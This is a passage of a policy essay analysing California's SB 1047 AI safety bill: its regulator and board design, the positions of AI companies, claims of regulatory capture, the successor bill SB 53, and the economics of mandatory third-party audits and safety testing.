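One of Ball's readers objected that legislators would respond to an AI scandal with or without the Division, and that a law passed in a panic might be worse than a modest regulator already in place. Ball called this reasonable, but thought there were cheaper ways to prepare than a permanent agency. Another reader already expected capture but thought reducing catastrophic risk was worth it. Much of this disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is, since Ball's hypothetical employee is idle only because the dangers that justified the Division never appear.

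### From the Division to the Board

The Assembly committee had some of the same worries. In June it gave the Division the power to adjust thresholds and accredit auditors, so one office would decide both who had to obey the law and how strictly. The committee therefore placed the Division under a five-member board, hoping that a mix of perspectives would keep its work "fair and free of bias". The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on July 3, kept the fees. In August the legislature removed the Division from the bill and enlarged the board.

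| | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes rules and guidance | Frontier Model Division, supervised by a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Funding | Fees from developers | No fee provision in the sections creating the Board |
| Who receives compliance statements and incident reports | The Division | The Attorney General |
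| Who can sue developers over safety violations | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| Conflict-of-interest rule for board members | None | No financial interest in an entity the board regulates |

The California Legislature's final text divided the nine seats as follows.

| Appointed by | Members |
|---|---|
| Governor, with Senate confirmation | One from the open-source community; one from the AI industry; one expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; one expert in AI safety; one expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
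| Speaker of the Assembly | Two academics with expertise in AI |
| Senate Rules Committee | Two members, with no required background |

The August amendments ended the dependence on fees. They also set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning costs, so the state could no longer extend the law to cheap fine-tuned models for schools. They did less to reduce political pressure, because without fees the Board would presumably have relied on the ordinary state budget, which legislators control. Ball's imaginary employee had worried about the Division's budget for the same reason.

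### Whom the conflict-of-interest rule covered

The ban on financial interests in any entity "subject to regulation by the board" would have excluded employees and shareholders of the largest labs, even from the seat reserved for the AI industry. That member would have had to come from a company the law did not cover, an odd requirement for a body designed to serve the leading labs. But the member could still have had a commercial interest in the Board's decisions. A startup founder, for example, might have favored strict guidance if the startup competed with the labs, or lenient guidance if it bought access to their models.

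The ban probably covered people with a stake in auditing firms, because auditors would have had to follow binding rules approved by the Board, and the Attorney General could have fined them for deliberately or recklessly breaking those rules. People with a stake in firms that only tested models for developers were probably not covered, because the bill put duties on the developers that bought such tests, not on the sellers. A shareholder in a testing firm might have sat on the Board and voted for guidance that recommended more testing.

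The bill also required members to stay free of "direct and indirect external influence" and avoid any occupation incompatible with their duties. These conditions might have excluded someone who worked at a testing firm, but they were vague, and the bill created no procedure for judging violations. Another California law, the Political Reform Act of 1974, bars state officials, including many agency employees, from taking part in decisions in which they have a financial interest, so the shareholder might have had to abstain from some votes.

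The bill left a larger gap by applying its own ban only to Board members, although the Government Operations Agency would have drafted the rules. An unpaid adviser with shares in an AI company, or a staff member paid through an outside group's grant, could have helped the agency write its guidance without breaking the ban. The bill neither provided for grant-funded staff nor prohibited them. An agency short of expertise would have been tempted to accept free help from AI companies or safety advocates. The June text had also required the Division to appoint two advisory committees, one on open-source AI and one on emergencies, with no conflict rule for either. The final text dropped both committees.

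### Dismissal by the appointing authority

Board members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years. The bill barred them from taking instructions from anyone, but it let the governor dismiss five of the nine without giving a reason. The governor would have needed the Senate's approval to replace them. The Government Operations Agency is also part of the governor's administration, so the governor could have influenced both the drafting of rules and their approval.

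This arrangement would have offered more protection against companies than against politicians. A governor could have removed a member who had grown too close to an AI lab. But a governor who wanted to please a union, or a large donor from the AI industry, could have pressured a majority of the Board. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would have made Ball's schools scenario less likely, but they would also have made a captured member harder to remove.

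### Whether the Division survived "in all but name"

The August amendments did not satisfy Ball, who wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the Division still existed "in all but name" because the Board had taken over most of its important functions. One of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, partly confirmed this. In its *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that the Division's "three most important responsibilities" had moved to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.

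However, the agency would have written the guidance, and the Board could only have approved or rejected it, so Ball was wrong to say that the Board would issue it. If AI companies had captured the Board, they could have blocked new thresholds and kept the original ones in force, but they could not have used the Board to write looser ones.

Ball also predicted, with some reason, that the guidance would become "de facto rules". Developers only had to consider it, but a developer that ignored it might have struggled to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic pointed out that the same agency would write the voluntary guidance and the binding rules for mandatory audits. It did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement, but it found the bill's language ambiguous.

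The main argument against Ball is that neither the Board nor the agency could have enforced the law. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that enforcement would continue through the Attorney General's office. That office, which has plenty of other work, would also have received the paperwork that Ball imagined a bored employee rereading. Ball had told a reader in June that the Attorney General or other law enforcement would be best placed to make narrow interventions. He objected to a staff that did nothing but regulate advanced AI. By that standard, the August amendments removed much of the danger he had described, although the agency would still have needed some people to revise the thresholds and guidance every year.

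Californians elect their Attorney General, who may want the support of the same unions and donors. Although the main penalties now required harm or an imminent threat, the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an order against any violation before harm occurred. Anthropic called this "a vector for overreach" and urged the state not to "commandeer" the law for unrelated goals. Ball feared something similar. Calvin replied that California courts grant such orders only to prevent irreparable injury.

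Some supporters of regulation thought the amendments weakened the bill too much. An article in Tech Policy Press said the technology lobby had forced Wiener to "effectively erase" the bill's enforcement mechanisms. Anthropic had asked the legislature to eliminate the Division, partly because it might pursue a "political agenda", and the legislature did so within a month. A company that expected to be regulated had helped remove its future regulator. But "erase" is too strong, because the Attorney General could still sue. Anthropic had also proposed that the agency should only be able to raise the main threshold, but the final bill let the agency lower it too.

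### Later designs

The legislature gave officials much less discretion in SB 53. According to a California Legislature analysis, developers report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Department of Technology only advises legislators on which models the law should cover. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation, but the legislature deleted that power. Officials who want to extend the law to AI tutors would therefore have to ask legislators openly. The drawback is that the law may fall behind the technology. Enforcement doesn't depend on fees. According to another California Legislature analysis, the Department of Justice was expected to need about $2 million a year from the state's general fund for eight positions.

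A proposed ballot initiative that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January 2026 revived the idea of fee funding. It would create a seven-member California AI Safety Commission, funded entirely by the companies it regulates, at a likely cost of tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would have to submit plans to address several kinds of harm, including "workforce displacement", and the commission could revoke their certifications. Ball had expected pressure to protect jobs to build gradually inside an agency created for another purpose, but the initiative would make protecting jobs part of the regulator's role from the start.

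## Did the largest AI companies want the bill?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047. Anthropic gave it cautious approval after the August amendments, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, endorsed it. If the bill would have protected the leading AI labs from competition, they should have supported it, or at least stayed neutral. Many people already suspected the labs of wanting regulation for that reason, and Fortune (2024) traced part of the suspicion to May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI.

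### Where each company stood

OpenAI took no public position for six months after Wiener introduced the bill. On August 21, 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose it. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and federal agencies have the expertise to manage them (OpenAI, 2024). He said that if states competed with those agencies for scarce specialists, both would be weaker. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

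Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI did object to state agencies overseeing safety protocols, but it did not dispute the audits, the thresholds or what the protocols had to contain. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reported that Wiener said he would support a strong federal law that overrode California's. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether California should wait for Congress.

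However, OpenAI's federal alternative was much weaker. In its letter, OpenAI supported three bills in Congress. It said one would give congressional backing to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would promote AI education. None of these aims requires a developer to test a model or write a safety plan.

Google and Meta had objected earlier in the summer. The Assembly Judiciary Committee listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a June letter to Wiener, Meta complained that nobody had yet developed benchmarks for the bill's required safety tests. It also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California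 Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

A Microsoft lobbyist told the journalist Lovely that the company was officially neutral on the bill but preferred a national law (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024). Of the large companies' positions, this comes closest to fitting the capture charge, because a company that expected to profit from a rule might well keep quiet about it. But Microsoft might also have stayed neutral because others were already fighting the bill.

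Musk wrote on August 26 that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill", as Fortune (2024) reported. He called it "a tough call" and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. Axios suggested that his motives might be more complicated, since he had earlier called for a six-month pause in AI development while continuing his own AI projects. His support fits poorly with the entrenchment theory, because xAI was a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, much like the well-funded challengers that Andreessen Horowitz expected the bill to hurt. Musk may have hoped the bill would slow the leaders, or he may have thought the risks were serious.

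### The trade associations

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), or CalChamber, asked Newsom to veto the bill on September 6 on behalf of a coalition that included TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the National Venture Capital Association. It argued that the damage would go "far beyond 'Big Tech'", because startups and academics would lose the chance to build on the most capable models. CalChamber (2024) had already led a letter against the bill on March 26, when it also preferred federal action.

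Other associations took similar positions. SIIA, which represents software companies, welcomed some of the August amendments but still wanted federal officials to coordinate oversight. Chamber of Progress and NetChoice signed a separate veto request, which appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple all belonged to TechNet. Lovely argued that some companies were letting their trade associations speak for them, which is plausible because an association can take an unpopular position without drawing attention to any one member. But Transformer cautioned that a member may not share all of its association's views. Anthropic clearly disagreed with TechNet about SB 1047, since TechNet joined the request for a veto 16 days after Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed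 its costs. Membership alone therefore doesn't establish what Apple or Amazon wanted, and the companies' own letters are better evidence.

### What Anthropic asked for and obtained

Anthropic did not support the bill when it first wrote to the Assembly on July 23. It proposed that developers spending more than $100 million on a model should have to write and publish a safety and security protocol, but that the state should not decide what went into it. Under this proposal, the state could sue before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to adopt, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

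Anthropic wanted to limit early lawsuits mainly because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's safety policy, then found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with less experience might require the wrong precautions.

Anthropic was willing to accept more responsibility for misuse than the trade associations. CalChamber compared an AI developer to an engine maker that has to guarantee nobody will build a dangerous car with its engine. Anthropic agreed that a laptop manufacturer should not be liable for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but it argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse to help. It said developers therefore have a duty to investigate how others might misuse their models and to take reasonable measures to prevent it.

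The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final bill.

| Anthropic's request | Did the legislature agree? |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but it moved some of the Division's powers to another agency |
| Consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Remove price rules for computing and AI models | Yes |
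| Limit lawsuits before harm occurs | Partly: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could seek a court order against any violation |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: it adopted the $10 million figure but not the percentage |
| Allow the state to raise the main computing threshold but not lower it | No |
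| Extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days | No |
| Remove the duty of cloud providers to collect information on customers | No |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | No |

Wiener told Lovely that his team was positive about the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals, but he was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. On August 21, the same day Kwon wrote to Wiener, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain. It had promised to support the bill only if the legislature made all of its changes, and the letter did not formally endorse it.

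### Capture or ordinary lobbying

Some supporters of regulation thought Anthropic had damaged the bill. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* included SB 1047 among the bills that had lost some of their "teeth". A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that colleagues who worked on safety were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Wei, Ezell and colleagues use "capture" to mean that an industry weakens the rules that apply to it, and by that definition Anthropic's request deserves scrutiny.

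The limit on early lawsuits was the most important concession, and there is a good argument against it. The threat of paying for a catastrophe afterwards deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a company worth $20 billion releases a model that causes $100 billion of damage, it goes bankrupt but pays at most a fifth of the cost, so it has too little reason to prevent the damage. This problem grows with the size of the possible harm, and the bill was about very large harms. A state that can act before the harm avoids the problem, provided it can tell which precautions are inadequate.

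Anthropic doubted that the state could tell, and its own difficulties with its safety policy are some evidence for this. In its August letter, Anthropic acknowledged that publication alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices", so it also wanted incentives such as liability or insurance. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires evidence that the industry moved policy away from the public interest. Anthropic and its critics disagreed about which policy would serve the public better, and neither position was unreasonable.

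The concession also applied to every covered developer. It didn't exempt Anthropic alone or impose a new duty on its competitors, so it is a poor example of raising rivals' costs. Two of Anthropic's other requests fit that theory better.

One of the amendments Anthropic proposed was to make the quality of a company's safety protocol relevant to its liability. Anthropic said its safety policy was the first in the industry, and it complained in August that some companies still had none. A company that has already paid for a safety program benefits when its competitors have to pay for one too. But this advantage would probably have been small, because Google and OpenAI already had similar policies and 16 companies had promised in May 2024 to publish them. The companies that still needed a policy would also have been large enough to train a covered model.

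Anthropic's other request was to remove the rules against price discrimination, which might have protected small developers. It said these rules had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and might have unintended effects on the market. Anthropic had accepted $6 billion, according to Lovely, from Google and Amazon, which both sell cloud computing. A private motive seems most plausible for this request, though the rules were indeed unrelated to the bill's main purpose.

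Overall, Anthropic's conduct looks like ordinary lobbying by a company that the law would affect. It made its requests in a signed letter, gave reasons for most of them, and accepted a bill that left several unmet. But the requests weren't necessarily disinterested. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", and a legislator could reasonably have wondered whether a rule that Anthropic found so manageable was strict enough.

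### What the companies' opposition can prove

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which is strong evidence against the claim that the leading labs designed it for their own benefit. Newsom vetoed it after they and their associations had campaigned against it. If they had only pretended to oppose the bill to make it look tough, the pretense would have lost them a law they secretly wanted.

Air Street, a venture investor that opposed the bill, made a similar concession in *California’s AI bill was an avoidable disaster*. It called "regulatory capture" one of its allies' "loser arguments", and wrote that big technology companies might benefit from SB 1047 relative to their competitors but "didn't actually lobby for it". It compared the bill to European privacy law, which may have given large companies some advantages over small ones, but which the large companies would have killed if they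 could. Air Street also thought the capture argument was too complicated for busy legislators and likely to offend them by implying that their allies had duped them, though neither point bears on whether the argument is correct.

Opposition is much weaker evidence about the bill's effect on competition. A company can oppose a rule because it would be better off with no rule, even if the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose a law costs a large lab $30 million a year but drives a small competitor out of business, which raises the lab's profit by $10 million a year. The lab is $20 million a year worse off and will oppose the law, even though the law reduces competition. The argument that the bill would have left most small developers alone therefore has to rest on its thresholds.

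Meta's opposition is especially hard to interpret because the leading companies did not all have the same interests. Meta published the parameters of its Llama models for others to use. If the bill had discouraged such releases, companies that sold access to closed models would have lost a free competitor. Meta therefore had a reason to oppose the bill even if it would have helped OpenAI. OpenAI's opposition is more informative, since the company might have gained from fewer open releases but still opposed the bill.

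The timing of OpenAI's letter could also mean that the company did not mind burdens on other developers. It said nothing in public during the spring, when the performance clause might have covered cheaper models from smaller developers, and objected only after the legislature had narrowed the bill to expensive models like OpenAI's. However, Kwon's letter thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions, so OpenAI may have raised objections privately. It may also have spoken up in August because the bill was close to passing.

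All of these companies could have wanted regulation in general while opposing this bill. A federal law might have set a single set of rules for the whole country, and perhaps weaker ones. Waiting for that law might also have meant having no rules for some time. Fortune reported in July 2024 that Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after the November elections. A company that asks for federal regulation at such a time may sincerely prefer it, but it also benefits from the delay.

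*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, suggests that a company's public positions reveal only part of its influence. The researchers interviewed 17 experts about how industry shapes American policy on general-purpose AI and counted the interviews in which each method came up.

| Method of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
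| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management: control over what others learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture: influence over news coverage | 7 |

These figures show what a small group of experts believed, not how much each method changed policy, and the study was not specifically about SB 1047. Still, the experts mentioned agenda-setting more often than lobbying, and agenda-setting may have mattered here too. The written protocol at the center of the bill resembled the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already adopted. The labs could have influenced what legislators thought a safety law should contain long before any of them wrote a letter about the bill.

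### SB 53 and the accusation against Anthropic

The companies' positions on SB 53, Wiener's narrower 2025 bill, provide a second test. On September 9, 2025, a California Legislature analysis listed no frontier AI lab as a supporter or opponent. Two days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic as a supporter. It listed CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association as opposed unless amended. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

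OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had joined a suitable federal or European safety arrangement. The final bill moved toward this by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules or guidance that met certain conditions.

SB 53 gave Anthropic much of what the legislature had refused it a year earlier. Large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, and the state penalizes them if they violate those frameworks or make materially false statements about them. Developers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, the same period Anthropic requested in 2024. As Anthropic had also wanted, the whistleblower protections no longer cover contractors. But the law omits Anthropic's proposal to make a developer with a poor protocol share liability for a catastrophe.

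Anthropic does not deserve all the credit or blame for this. Newsom's veto had shown that he would not accept a law like SB 1047, and he then appointed a working group whose recommendations emphasized transparency. The committee wrote that the legislature had narrowed SB 53 to "address opposition concerns". Among other changes, the legislature dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic had asked for neither change in its 2024 letter. The heavier duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

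In October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. He had already supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed.

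Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for businesses with less than $500 million in revenue to protect startups. He said startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but few startups train models that large, and those duties are light.

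Sacks was right that Anthropic had lobbied for state regulation and that a company can profit from rules it supports. His claim about startups is much weaker, because Anthropic and its largest competitors bear most of SB 53's costs. A more convincing charge, though nearly the opposite of what Sacks meant, would be that Anthropic helped produce a law that requires too little of Anthropic.

Other labs have become more willing to accept state laws of this kind. When New York enacted a transparency law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it but still asked for federal legislation. In 2024 OpenAI had rejected any state regulation of frontier models, so either it had changed its view of state regulation or it found the newer laws more acceptable.

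Y Combinator organized the startups' letter against SB 1047, but in 2026 it joined one of that bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, in sponsoring Wiener's SB 1074. The new bill would stop online platforms worth at least $1 trillion from favoring their own products, and is explicitly meant to help smaller competitors. Google opposed it, as it had opposed SB 1047, which critics said would entrench Google. Google's opposition is therefore weak evidence of how either bill would affect competition.

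## Would the bill have enriched auditors and safety-testing firms?

Auditors and safety-testing firms, as well as the largest AI companies, might have profited from SB 1047. The final bill would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year, and its testing requirements might have brought customers to firms that test AI models for dangerous abilities. The day after the veto, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the bill would have "created an AI safety auditing industry" and a regulator to oversee it.

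### From Ball's remark to a charge of capture

Ball complained that SB 1047 tried to do too much at once and that the public had seriously debated only its liability rules. He did not accuse auditors of writing the bill or lobbying for it. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces and named audits of frontier models as one that might lead to "something sensible". In 2025, his *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed that private bodies, supervised by the government, should certify developers that chose to take part. So he did not object to private firms earning money by checking AI companies.

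A critic could make a stronger case than Ball did. Auditors can charge more when the law forces companies to buy audits, and the higher fees give them both the money and a reason to lobby for longer audits and lower thresholds. In Yandle's analogy, they would be the bootleggers. How well this describes SB 1047 depends on who wanted the mandate, how easily new auditors could have entered the market and how much money was at stake.

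### How audits became mandatory

The bill did not require outside audits when it reached the Assembly. The June 5, 2024 text required a developer's safety protocol to provide for audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", so a company could have used its own staff where that seemed appropriate. The Frontier Model Division would have run an optional scheme to accredit outside auditors.

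The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill on June 18 to require outside audits. According to a California Legislature analysis, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model, starting in January 2028. The developer would also have had to include a certificate in its yearly filing to the Division. Accreditation would have lasted three years and could have been extended.

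The committee described the mandate as its own amendment and did not mention a request from anyone. It gave no specific reason for the change, but it began its analysis with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that those companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". It described the bill's supporters as advocacy groups. Auditors may have spoken to legislators privately, but the public record contains little evidence that they obtained the mandate for themselves.

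By August 22 the legislature had rewritten the clause again. The new version would have started audits two years earlier, in January 2026, but it dropped the accreditation scheme and no longer required developers to have a certificate to release a model.

| | Text of June 5 | Committee's June amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did developers have to hire an outside auditor? | No | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, every year from 2026 |
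| Did they need the auditor's approval to release a model? | No | Yes | No |
| Who could perform the audit? | Anyone, with optional accreditation | Only auditors accredited by the state | Anyone independent who followed best practices and, later, state rules |

The June version would have been the most valuable to auditors. A lab that expected to earn $5 million a week from a new model would rather have paid an auditor an extra $4 million than waited a week for a cheaper one. If the Division had been slow to accredit competitors, the first few firms could have charged very high prices. Slow accreditation would have given them the control over entry that Stigler thought industries wanted most from the state.

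The final version gave auditors two more years of sales but took away most of their bargaining power. A developer unhappy with one firm's price could have gone to another, and a late or critical audit would not by itself have stopped a release. An influential auditing lobby would presumably have tried to keep the certificate and the accreditation scheme. When writing its rules, the state might have restored some restrictions on who could audit, but the bill didn't require it to.

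### What the final audit covered

An auditor would have checked whether the developer had complied with the bill's safety duties, a different job from testing the model. The California Legislature's final text required a report, signed by the lead auditor, that assessed the developer's compliance steps in detail, identified any violations, and recommended improvements. The auditor also had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority.

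Some of this work would have been simple. The bill required developers to write their protocols in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. If a protocol required a certain test before release, the auditor could ask for the results. But the audit also covered duties that involved judgment, such as taking reasonable care to put safeguards in place. An auditor can't assess those without understanding how someone might misuse a model, and fewer firms would have had that expertise.

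The developer would have published a redacted copy of the report and sent it to the Attorney General, who could request the full version. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material. An auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation, or who deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules, would have faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, up to a total of $10 million for related violations.

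The rules on independence were less complete. The Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027, to issue binding requirements on the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. For up to a year, developers would have had to buy audits with no standards beyond the word "independent" and whatever auditors considered best practice. The final text did not specify whether a firm could audit a company that also bought safety tests or software from it. An ordinary reading of "independent" might have ruled out the worst conflicts of interest, but the agency would probably have had to settle the question.

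The clause also appears to have contained drafting errors. It required auditors to follow regulations issued under the subdivision on computing thresholds, but the audit rules were in the next one. The penalty section cited the paragraph on publishing audit reports, which was the developer's job, when it probably should have cited the following paragraph, on false statements by auditors. A court could have worked out the intended meaning, but the mistakes suggest the legislature revised the clause in a hurry.

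### How much the audits might have been worth

The direct market for audits would have been small because the bill covered so few companies. Each covered developer would have had to hire an auditor once a year, regardless of how many covered models it had. Probably no company had crossed the bill's thresholds by June 2024.

The table multiplies assumed numbers of developers by assumed prices. The middle price, $1 million, is half the $2 million that the earlier example allowed for a developer's entire yearly compliance cost.

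| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Price of a yearly audit | $500,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Total yearly sales | $2.5 million | $10 million | $200 million |

The price of an audit is the least certain figure. The high case assumes 20 companies with covered models, each paying an auditor a tenth of what the smallest covered model cost in computing. It is included mainly to show how favorable conditions would have to be for auditors to earn that much. For audits to become a billion-dollar industry with ten customers, each would have had to pay $100 million a year, as much as the computing cost of training the smallest covered model.

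These figures are sales, and profits would have been lower because auditors would have had to pay scarce technical experts. Ten million dollars a year would have meant little to a large accounting firm but could have meant a great deal to a startup with 20 employees. A small total market therefore does not rule out a strong private interest in the bill.

The market might also have grown. More companies would have crossed the threshold as spending on AI increased, and from 2027 the state could have lowered the computing threshold. Auditors would have had a reason to ask for a lower threshold, but the $100 million minimum for new models would have limited their gains. Other states might have copied the mandate, although one audit could perhaps have satisfied several similar laws.

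### The market for safety tests

Firms that test models had a less direct interest in the bill. Before release, a developer had to assess whether its model could cause a critical harm and had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. But the final bill let developers do all of this testing themselves. A developer that did use outside testers to confirm its compliance had to give the state their contact details.

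The June 5 text came closer to a mandate. It required a developer to explain how its testing took account of modifications by "third-party experts" trying to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, which resembles the work that specialist testing firms sell. A developer would have found it hard to satisfy that clause without hiring, or at least consulting, outsiders. The final text required only that the testing procedure assess the risks of such modifications, and did not mention outside experts. So the legislature made the bill less favorable to testing firms while making audits compulsory.

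The final bill would probably have increased demand for outside tests even without requiring them. A court would have considered how rigorously a developer had investigated the risks and how its precautions compared with its competitors'. If three leading labs hired outside testers, the fourth would have worried about having to explain to a judge why it hadn't. Auditors might also have recommended more testing. This added demand for testing is the most likely way SB 1047 would have increased the revenue of a company like Gray Swan, which sells safety tests, not compliance audits.

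However, only the additional spending counts as a benefit from the bill. Labs used outside testers before Wiener introduced the bill. For example, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. If a lab would have spent $3 million a year on outside tests anyway and the bill raised this to $4 million, the testing firms would have gained $1 million a year.

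If ten developers each released two covered models a year and bought an extra $500,000 of testing per model, testing firms' sales would rise by $10 million a year, the same as the middle estimate for audits. This figure is even less certain than the audit estimate, because a company can always run more tests, while an audit has a fairly definite end. A serious accident at any lab might have multiplied spending on tests, with or without SB 1047.

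### Who pays the auditor

A different objection is that the audits might have been too weak to be worth buying. Under SB 1047, each developer would have chosen its own auditor and, in practice, paid for the audit. An auditor that wanted to be hired again the next year would have had a reason to limit what it reported.

Financial auditing has the same problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about as much from the energy company Enron for consulting and other services as it did for auditing, and it approved accounts that hid large debts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, and by creating a board to inspect the auditors. Credit-rating agencies, which usually collect their fees from the companies whose bonds they rate, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that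 failed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The ratings were also wrong because the agencies' models underestimated how many borrowers might default at once, and the fees gave the agencies little reason to question those models.

Auditors under SB 1047 might have had a stronger incentive to please each client than large accounting firms do. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. If only ten companies had to buy AI audits and a specialist firm served two of them for equal fees, losing one would have halved its audit income.

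The fines might not have been enough to offset this. If an auditor earned $1 million a year from a developer and expected to keep the contract for five years, reporting a serious violation might have put $5 million at risk. The maximum fine for a first false report was $50,000, or 1 percent of that. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, and a scandal might have ruined the auditor's reputation. However, the fines mainly covered deliberate or reckless violations of the audit rules, so an auditor who was merely too trusting was unlikely to be fined.

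There is still a good case for requiring audits. Without them, the Attorney General would have learned about a developer's conduct mostly from the developer's own yearly statement and from whistleblowers. Even a friendly auditor would have had to examine confidential records and sign a public report, and might have hesitated to certify that a company had run a test when the records showed otherwise. Audits would have been most reliable on factual questions like this and least reliable on whether a remaining risk was "unreasonable", where an auditor could favor a client without saying anything plainly false.

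The whistleblower rules might also have helped. In the California Legislature's final text, they treated contractors who assessed the risk of critical harm as employees, so an outside tester who thought a lab was hiding a danger could have gone to the Attorney General with legal protection against retaliation by the lab. The protection may also have extended to people working on audits, though the bill did not mention them explicitly.

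The state could have assigned auditors itself and paid them from a fund that all developers contributed to. An auditor would then not have risked losing a customer by being strict. But auditors would have had a reason to lobby the state officials who decided which firms got the work, and critics would probably have objected to the fund as they had objected to the Frontier Model Division's fees. Choosing auditors at random from a list would have reduced favoritism, as long as the list included enough qualified firms.

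### Audits after the veto

A 2025 version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two other bills that regulate AI auditors without guaranteeing them customers. One was SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, whose office called the bill's framework "voluntary" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognizes as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. Hiring one may help a developer in court, because an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence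 if someone sues over harm from the model.

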